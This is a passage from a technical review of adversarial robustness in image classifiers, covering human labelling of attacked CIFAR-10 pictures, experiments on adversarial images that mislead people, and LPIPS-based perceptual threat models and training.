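The ceiling is less precise than it looks. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data gives an E of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87% on the same straight line. With synthetic pictures of the quality they had, E is about 0.56 and the ceiling is 84%. The accuracies used to fit the line also come from an attack that needs less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give accuracies about one point higher.

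More importantly, E describes one family of networks trained in one way, so another design might have a lower limit. The formula doesn't show whether the remaining 10% of errors come from the networks or from the pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label the pictures.

### How well people did on the attacked pictures

The best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack, including 632 that it mislabels even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629, choosing among the ten classes and marking each answer as low or high confidence. They then labelled the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, also labelled the attacked versions.

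The three people's average accuracy came to 90.46% of the whole test set. This figure includes 7,371 pictures they never saw. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label every attacked picture that the network had got right, and added the average number of correct answers on the rest, which works out at 1,675:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The judges were right on only 64% of the pictures they labelled. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 pictures correctly, or 44%, which gives it 85.31% by the same method.

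The assumption probably overstates people's accuracy. If people mislabelled 2% of the 7,371 pictures, their accuracy would fall to 89.0%. The attack was also designed to fool the network rather than the judges, and the experiments with handwritten digits showed that a search aimed at misleading people can find many more misleading changes within the same budget. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore call the figure an upper bound on average human performance.

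The attack caused only some of the judges' mistakes. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. They labelled 85% to 89% of the originals correctly, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. They would therefore have made some 300 to 400 of their 954 mistakes without any attack, because many of the photographs the network got wrong are tiny and unclear. The attack itself accounts for about six points of the 9.5% human error rate, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues attribute all of the roughly 10% to it.

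They take the close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling as support for both. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the ceiling could be 87%, and the human figure rests on an untested assumption and includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. Better evidence is that all three judges did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which would not happen if the budget always preserved what a picture shows.

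### Which pictures no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four judges, counting GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures were valid. The other 727 make up about 7% of the test set.

In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one attacked picture of a cat looks like a bird. The benchmark counted the network's answers on these pictures as errors, even though most people's answers had changed in the same way. In an invariance-based adversarial example, by contrast, people change their answer and the network does not. The other invalid pictures show no clear object.

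Three judges are too few to establish the correct label of a doubtful picture. Tramèr and colleagues had used 40 people for their handwritten digits. The three judges also belonged to the research team and knew that the pictures had been attacked. Their familiarity with CIFAR-10 probably made them better than most people at recognising its classes, but they may still have expected to find unrecognisable pictures.

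The answers from GPT-4, the fourth judge, are weak evidence of what people would see, because it is a machine-learning model and was much less accurate than the human judges. But including it can't have increased the number of invalid pictures. Under the rule, an extra judge can only make a picture valid, by answering correctly.

The rule can err in both directions. Suppose a picture looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each judge picks one of the two at random. The probability that at least two of the four pick the original label is 11/16, or 69%, so most such pictures would count as valid even though nobody could tell what they showed. But a picture counts as invalid if one person recognises it with low confidence and the other three get it wrong. So 727 is a rough estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that other people could test them.

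Even with this uncertainty, the examples show that 8/255 does not guarantee an unchanged label. How often the label changes depends partly on the network under attack. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on networks trained to be robust mislead people more easily than attacks on other networks. Faint patterns that mean nothing to people can fool a fragile network, but to fool a robust one, the attacker may have to alter features that people also use.

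The problem also affects training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse after the weaker attack they used during adversarial training, and it looks like something between a horse and a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse. They present this as a preliminary finding and don't estimate how many training pictures are affected.

### A benchmark without the invalid pictures

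Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid pictures from the test, which leaves 9,273. Both the network and the people then score higher:

| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The network's score rises by almost six points without any change to the network, but the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures can explain why a model that labels them as people do would score below 100%, but not why the network does so much worse than people.

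The new score also corrects errors in only one direction, because the judges looked only at pictures that had fooled the network. Some of the other 7,371 may no longer match their labels, but the benchmark still counts them as successes because the network kept its old answer. A complete correction would require people to label all 10,000 attacked pictures.

They would have to do so again for each new model, because AutoAttack changes a picture differently depending on the model it is attacking. A photograph that becomes unrecognisable in an attack on one network might remain clear in an attack on another. The 727 pictures are a fair correction for the network that produced them, but the same list can't simply be reused for other networks.

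The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has since risen to at least 75.28%, the highest figure among the RobustBench models in Bunzel's *VanillaBench*. This increase closes about a tenth of the gap between Bartoldson and colleagues' result and the predicted ceiling.

The ceiling applies only to a model that labels pictures as people do. A model could score above 90% by giving the original label even when it no longer fits the picture, as the certified digit classifier did. Without human labels for the attacked pictures, that would count as an improvement on the benchmark.

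## Adversarial images that fool people

Judges made more mistakes on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that an attack designed for a network can also mislead people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used this possibility to argue against defining adversarial examples as imperceptible. That definition would rule out adversarial images that fool people before anyone ran an experiment, because someone who gives a new answer has perceived something different.

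For the same reason, they rejected defining adversarial examples as images on which a model disagrees with people. It is hard to say what counts as a mistake in recognising an altered picture, so they used the label people had given the original. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they assumed that a small perturbation did not change that label.

### Noticing a change and changing an answer

"Imperceptible" can mean that people do not notice the perturbation, or that it has no effect on what they see. The argument depends on the second meaning. Someone who glances at an altered photograph of a cat may say "dog" and believe it was an ordinary picture of a dog, in which case the perturbation has changed the answer without being noticed. Another viewer may see coloured noise all over the cat and still say "cat".

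Even a viewer who can compare an image with the original could be influenced by a change without noticing it. Suppose people call one version a dog in 52% of trials and the other in 48%. They might all say the two versions look identical, even though the perturbation affects their answers. Whether a change counts as imperceptible can therefore depend on whether researchers ask people if they see it or measure its effect on their choices.

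So the argument works against a definition that requires people's answers to stay the same, but it does not show that an image has to look altered to fool people.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations change people's answers, and made the perturbations large enough to notice. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns, then pressed one of two buttons to classify it. The short exposure caused some errors even on unaltered pictures, which made small effects easier to measure. It also left less time for feedback between the brain's visual areas, a kind of processing that most image classifiers lack.

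Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's brain, so the researchers attacked networks and hoped that the perturbations would also work on people. They attacked ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. No pixel value could change by more than 32 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attack pushed each picture towards the other class in its pair, so that the networks labelled a cat as a dog, for example.

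Noise can also cause errors by making a picture harder to recognise. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. A flipped perturbation keeps its size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a limit of 40 steps, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Poor image quality would not make people favour "dog", even if it made the aeroplane hard to recognise. Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for the spider and snake pair. The bias was clear in quick answers but not in slow ones.

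Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that when the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval), and Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, was 0.66. The effect did not appear in everyone. Accuracy was lower with the aligned perturbations in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for each pair of classes they saw.

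Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class of the pictures, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with cats and dogs and no time limit. People mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures, so extra time did not remove the effect entirely. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the aligned perturbations may have hidden details that people need to tell the classes apart. Hidden details could also explain some of the errors in the 63-millisecond experiment, but not why people preferred "dog" when the picture showed an aeroplane.

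### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2 to 16 steps, again with no time limit. People with unlimited time usually name the main object in a picture correctly, which hides any weaker influence from the perturbation. So the researchers showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions contained the same object, so the object itself gave no reason to choose one over the other.

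They ran three versions of this test, each with about 390 participants:

- Both pictures showed a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' score for "cat" and the other lowered it.
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- The photograph again showed something else. One perturbation pushed it towards "cat" and the other towards a third class, such as "truck".

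In each test, people chose the networks' favoured version slightly more often than chance. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, they chose it 53% to 55% of the time in the first test and 55% to 57% in the other two.

Each test has a possible flaw. In the first, one perturbation might simply have sharpened the cat and the other blurred it. In the second, people might have picked the version that looked more distorted, although a further control suggested that they did not. The third avoids both problems, because people chose differently from the same two pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. But its questions are odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

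In the third test, with perturbations of two pixel steps, the smallest size, people chose the networks' favoured version on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If people followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, they followed it on 4% of trials, since 0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

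The experiment shows that a very small change can influence how people compare pictures, but not that it alters what they think a picture is. When participants classified single pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

The result also supports the distinction between noticing a change and responding to it. Many viewers would probably miss a change of two steps, judging by Redgrave and Czajka's survey. But Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask people whether they could see a difference between the two versions, so some may have noticed one.

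### Attacks made with robust networks

Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network, and a "wormhole" is a small change to a picture that makes people see it as belonging to a very different category.) Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no flashing patterns afterwards.

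The largest perturbations in the main experiments had an L2 norm of 30, on images with 150,528 values. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 20 pixel steps. Its norm is 2.5 times the largest that a budget of 8/255 allows, but less than a quarter of the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

People can recognise pictures with random noise of this size. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 network also had very little effect on people's answers. But Gaziv and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to resist L2 changes of up to 3, and when they used it to make the perturbations, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original category.

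The attack could also steer people toward a chosen category, which they selected 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from that category, within the same limit on pixel changes, did not have this effect. The method also worked on pictures collected from the internet (55%) and even on random noise (70%).

Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category, so these results do not depend on a very short glimpse. But participants had to pick one of nine animal categories and could not answer "none of these" or "a dog with strange markings". This restriction matters most for the pictures made from noise, which Gaziv and colleagues say were often unconvincing for some categories.

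People were still harder to mislead than the robust network. It typically took a perturbation about twice as large to change their answers at the same rate.

Combining attacks on many networks can also reveal features that people use. For each of 200 photographs, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Averaging cancelled out much of the noise in the individual perturbations, and what remained often had a recognisable shape, such as the outline of a shark.

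They then showed people only the averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them visible. Choosing from a list of 20 classes, people identified the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations also fooled networks more often than perturbations from a single network did. When each pixel value was changed by about five steps, the averaged perturbations cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while those from a single network cut it to 63.3%.

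The shapes were mostly negatives of the original object, which reduce its contrast when added to the picture. Menn and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a chosen class more often add features of that class. They did not test whether the averaged perturbations mislead people, but the recognisable shapes help explain how an attack on many networks could do so.

### Guessing what a network will answer

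Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the label. Many of the pictures were computer-generated patterns, such as a golden blob that a network labels "bagel", rather than altered photographs. Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

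Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object to measuring agreement with the network by counting the participants who beat chance. In one experiment, people saw 48 patterns and chose from 48 labels each time. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched the network's label at least twice as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. By this count, 88% of participants agreed, but so would about 45% of people guessing at random. On average, people matched the network on only 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance.

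The table gives the average agreement in several of the experiments, as Dujmović and colleagues calculated it from the original data.

| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
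| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also found that how often people agree with the network depends heavily on the wrong labels they are offered. They showed people ten of the patterns, each with four labels. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, they chose it 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, one pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve. The network labelled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. In a further experiment with new static-like patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

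Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An image classifier can't express this difference, because it has to assign a label. Zhou and Firestone's experiments show that many adversarial pictures bear some resemblance to the label the network gives them, but Dujmović and colleagues show that the resemblance is often too vague to single out that label.

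Neither paper shows that people make the same mistakes as networks. For the altered digits, Zhou and Firestone excluded the original digit as an answer and asked people which other digit the machine might have chosen. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image, but attribute this to the limits of eyes and monitors rather than to the way people classify objects.

### The crocodile conjecture

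Vision researchers Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos think it exceedingly unlikely that true adversarial examples exist for people. In their 2023 paper, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, they use the narrow definition of an adversarial example and add that a real attack should work on any picture and be able to produce any label. Hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and familiar visual illusions don't qualify, because they depend on particular images.

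Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of up to 0.01 of the brightness range per pixel value, or about 2.5 steps, can make people classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. ResNet-50 does make this mistake. They argue that people rely heavily on an object's shape, which such a small change can't alter much. A counterexample would have to fool people who are choosing between "banana" and "crocodile" and can look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

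Wichmann and Geirhos do not think that the 63-millisecond experiment comes close to showing that people are vulnerable under ordinary conditions. It used pairs of related classes, and people already misclassified about a quarter of the unaltered pictures. The pictures also extended well beyond the centre of vision, where eyesight is sharpest. These were sensible choices for detecting a small effect, but they made the experiment unlike ordinary viewing.

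The later experiments each meet some of the conditions, but not all of them:

| Study | Size of change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 steps per value | 63 to 71 milliseconds | 4 to 9 points more errors between related classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 2 steps per value in the smallest condition | Unlimited | 52% chose the version that networks favoured |
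| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 norm of 30, or about 20 steps per value if spread evenly | 200 milliseconds | 60% chose the targeted category |

Veerabadran and colleagues stayed within the conjecture's limit and gave people enough time, but they measured a preference between two pictures rather than a change of category. Gaziv and colleagues changed the category, often to a very different one. But the conjecture lets each value change by at most 0.01, which gives an L2 norm of at most 3.9, and their budget was almost eight times that.

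These experiments therefore do not refute the conjecture, but it covers only very small changes. It leaves open whether people would give the same answers under the worst perturbation of 8 steps, let alone 16.

### Which label is correct?

When people label an image differently after a glimpse than after a careful look, the careful answer is the better guide to the correct label. A person who glimpses an altered image of a cat and says "dog" has therefore made a mistake, which others can confirm by looking longer. So adversarial examples for people can exist even though human judgement determines the correct label.

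This solution fails if careful viewers change their answers too. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would then need better evidence of the correct label than people's answers.

The picture's history could provide such evidence, as with an altered cheque, but only for some tasks. If someone photographs a dog and alters the file until most people see a bird, "dog" is correct only if the task is to say which animal was photographed. The researchers who altered handwritten digits were trying to change what people saw, but Gaziv and colleagues used an ordinary attack on a robust network. A standard robustness test with the same budget could therefore change what people see without anyone intending it.

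It is uncertain how many of their pictures really changed label, because participants saw them for at most 800 milliseconds and had to choose from nine fixed answers, none of which could describe a mixture of two animals. An experiment with unlimited viewing time and free descriptions would give better evidence.

### Can human judgement still set the limit?

To use human judgement as a limit on perturbations, researchers must decide which human response matters. Requiring that people give the same answer after a careful look is better than requiring that a perturbation have no effect on their choices. The stricter rule would forbid even a change of two pixel steps. People still name the object correctly after much larger changes, so that rule would leave many pictures that people find easy out of the definition of robustness.

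As with the handwritten digits, applying that rule means testing the changes most likely to mislead people. The attack on the robust network shows that an L2 budget of 30 is not safe, though it would seem safe if tested only with random noise or an attack on an ordinary network.

Human labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to replace the judges with a robust network as well. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how well such networks agree with people. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist changes of 4/255, favoured different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

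Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other nine judges matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because the two in each pair always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. But a classifier that judged pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, and none of the four scored much higher than the others.

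A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these classifiers agreed with people more often.

The result is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings, because the generated pictures were not small alterations of photographs, and a network can be sensitive to some of the same things as people while placing the boundaries between classes elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues accept that there is a partial match. As evidence that images designed with robust networks also affect responses in the visual cortex of monkeys, they cite, among other work, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*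 (2025), a follow-up by Gaziv and others. Robust networks are therefore useful for finding changes that might mislead people, but people still have to judge the results.

People may also have weaknesses that no network shares. Reznik and colleagues mention a 2015 suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system could have its own weaknesses. Finding them would mean running the attack on one person's vision, which is very hard. So even if no attack developed on a network changes what careful viewers see, a better attack on people might still succeed within the same limit on pixel changes.

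## Perceptual distance as a replacement for pixel distance

People can't check every attacked picture, so training and testing need a limit that a computer can calculate. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) keep the traditional requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible, but replace the pixel norm with a distance intended to match human vision.

### Two ways that pixel norms fail

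A white greyscale picture, 32 pixels high and wide, has a black vertical line one pixel thick down the middle. Shifting the line one pixel to the right flips 64 pixels between black and white, while erasing it flips only 32. The table compares both changes with the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the line by one pixel | 1 | 8 | 64 |
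| Erase the line | 1 | 5.66 | 32 |
| Change every pixel by eight steps | 0.031 | 1.00 | 1,024 |

Under any of these norms, a bound large enough to allow the shift also allows the erasure, even though a viewer would hardly notice the shift and could not miss the erasure.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) consider whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two pictures to look alike. To show that it is not necessary, they use two CIFAR-10 photographs that Logan Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted and rotated, causing a classifier to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The pictures still look much the same, but in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, about nine times what a budget of 8/255 allows.

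To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to assign pictures to one of ten classes. Some people saw unaltered pictures, others saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third group saw pictures altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well as the network. One of the researchers made these changes to the digits by hand. For the photographs, a program lowered the similarity score SSIM while keeping the perturbation within the same norm limit. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original label.

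| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-altered digits were about as confident as the others, averaging 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5, so most of them probably saw a different digit. Average confidence was about 3 for the photographs altered to mislead people, compared with more than 4 for the originals, so many of the altered photographs had probably become hard to recognise without looking like something else.

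The perturbation budgets for the photographs were also large. A change of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits. Bartoldson and colleagues' labelling study is better evidence about the 8/255 budget.

SSIM is not a good replacement for pixel distance, because it fails in the same two ways. The shifted and rotated horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 against the original. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a copy of the original portrait with random noise.

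### How LPIPS compares two pictures

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), by Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues, introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS compares an image classifier's internal responses to two pictures instead of comparing their pixels. Each layer of the classifier divides the picture into a grid and produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each position. Each activation measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears in that part of the picture.

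Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the distance in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. Rescale the list at each position so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide the numbers from a layer with w × h positions by √(wh), so that layers with larger grids do not dominate.
4. Join all the numbers for a picture x into one long list, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

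d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

For example, suppose a network has one layer with four positions, and the two pictures' activations differ at only one of them. The activations there are (3, 4) for one picture and (4, 3) for the other. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and dividing by √4 gives (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). The distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Each activation summarises a patch of the picture, so a one-pixel shift usually affects the activations less than it affects the pixels.

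The original version of LPIPS also gives each kind of activation a weight learned from human judgements of similarity. It averages the weighted differences over all positions in a layer and then adds up the layers, as described in *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights because Zhang, Isola and colleagues had found that LPIPS matches human judgement well without them. On the human judgements that Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected, network activations matched people's answers much better than all earlier measures, even when the network had learned without labels.

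### Attacking within a perceptual limit

Ideally, Laidlaw and colleagues would allow every change too small for people to see. No program can calculate that set, so their neural perceptual threat model uses LPIPS as an approximation. For a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a picture x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

This limit is harder to enforce than an L-infinity limit, where an attack can simply pull back each pixel that has moved too far. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, instead subtracts a penalty when the picture exceeds the limit:

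maximise L(f(x̃), y) − λ max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

Here, L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten whenever the result falls outside the limit, up to a maximum of 100. If the final picture is still outside the limit, the attack moves it back towards the original.

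A second attack adapts projected gradient descent. At each step, it looks for the pixel changes that raise the loss most for a given change in the activations. It can therefore make large pixel changes where the activations hardly respond.

The perceptual distance can be computed with the classifier under attack or with a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues used a separate AlexNet to limit how far the images could be changed in their final tests.

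### Comparing the distance with human judgement

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS by showing people pairs of ImageNet photographs, one original and one attacked. People saw each picture for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, then said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. It covered seven kinds of attack, including both perceptual attacks, at three sizes each. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

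The larger an attack's average LPIPS distance, the more often people noticed a difference. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet's activations. Even distances computed from a network with random weights matched people's answers better than L2 distances did.

The correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it does not show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a particular photograph. The study also did not identify a point at which changes become invisible. Laidlaw and colleagues used the answers to choose small, medium and large limits that made the different attacks about equally noticeable. They set the LPIPS limit for CIFAR-10 at 0.5, but the study included no CIFAR-10 pictures.

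### Resistance to attacks not used in training

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, but the attacked pictures must stay within an LPIPS limit. To save time, it uses a simplified attack that sometimes exceeds the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack not used in training: L-infinity, L2, JPEG-based, warping and recolouring. The "all five" column gives the percentage of pictures that a network classified correctly under every one of these attacks.

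| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | All five | Lagrangian perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, using the network's own activations | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, using AlexNet's activations | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

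Perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy against all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally noticeable attacks can have very different pixel norms but tend to have similar LPIPS distances. An L-infinity budget would have to be huge to cover all of these attacks, while a moderate LPIPS limit covers most of them.

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where perceptual training reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks combined, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on whichever of the four did the most damage to each picture. The second network was more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 84.0% compared with 71.6%, but took four times as long to train. Laidlaw and colleagues thought its training needed too much computation to repeat on ImageNet, so perceptual training's lead there might have been smaller if they had included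 this stronger competitor.

None of the networks in the table was robust within the perceptual threat model itself. The Lagrangian attack reduced even the best one to 2.4% accuracy. Perceptual training protects against a wider range of known attacks, but networks trained this way still fail on nearly every picture when the attacker searches the whole permitted set.

### Objections to a learned distance

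LPIPS relies on a neural network, and attackers can fool that network too. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) cite several studies of such attacks and conclude that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable. An attacker might find a conspicuous change that barely affects the network's activations, and that change would then count as invisible under the threat model.

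Laidlaw and colleagues' study provides some reassurance, because it included images from attacks that stayed within an LPIPS limit. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier. To test the distance itself, researchers would have to search for the most noticeable change within the limit and show it to people.

Other researchers have tried to make perceptual distances harder to attack. Muthukumar and colleagues mention R-LPIPS and LipSim, both from 2023, and the earlier E-LPIPS, which combines many random transformations of the pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces LASI, a measure that uses no neural network and needs no training. It describes each picture by solving a weighted least-squares problem. This removes the network as a target, but an attacker could still search for changes that LASI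 underestimates.

Even a distance that matched human vision exactly would measure how similar two images look, not whether they show the same thing. A few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5 and leave most of the picture the same, while an obvious sticker in the corner of a photograph may not change what the photograph shows. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately exclude such visible patches from their threat model, which therefore does not cover every attack that preserves the label.

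Like a pixel norm, a perceptual distance needs a threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the point at which people notice a change may vary from picture to picture, but apply one limit to a whole dataset. Choosing that limit involves the same trade-off as choosing a budget for handwritten digits.

### A distance that always respects the label

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance fully aligned with the correct labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures that share its label than to any others.

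The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new picture the label of the closest stored example. Suppose we have an aligned distance for CIFAR-10 and store one correctly labelled picture from each of the ten classes. If a new picture shows a frog, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored frog than to the other nine pictures. The same holds for every class, so ten stored pictures are enough to classify every new picture correctly.

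The reverse is also true. Given a perfect classifier f, one can define

d(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

This distance is aligned, because pictures with the same label are always closer than pictures with different labels. But it does not measure differences in appearance, since pictures of a bullfrog and a tiny tree frog are at distance zero.

Even a perfect model of what people find similar would put some pictures with different labels closer together than some pictures with the same label. If the labels are "dog" and "wolf", for example, a husky looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua.

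The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that an imperfect one can still be useful.

### Making the limit depend on direction

Two changes of the same size can affect the label differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of at most 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat resemble a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size does not. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore propose projected displacement, a measure based on how far a change moves a picture towards pictures from other classes.

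To measure a change δ to a picture x, they take 50 representative training pictures from each other class. For each of these pictures, x̃, they calculate the direction from x to x̃, called u, and how far δ moves along it. They divide the result by half the distance to x̃ and keep the largest value:

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ · u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂)

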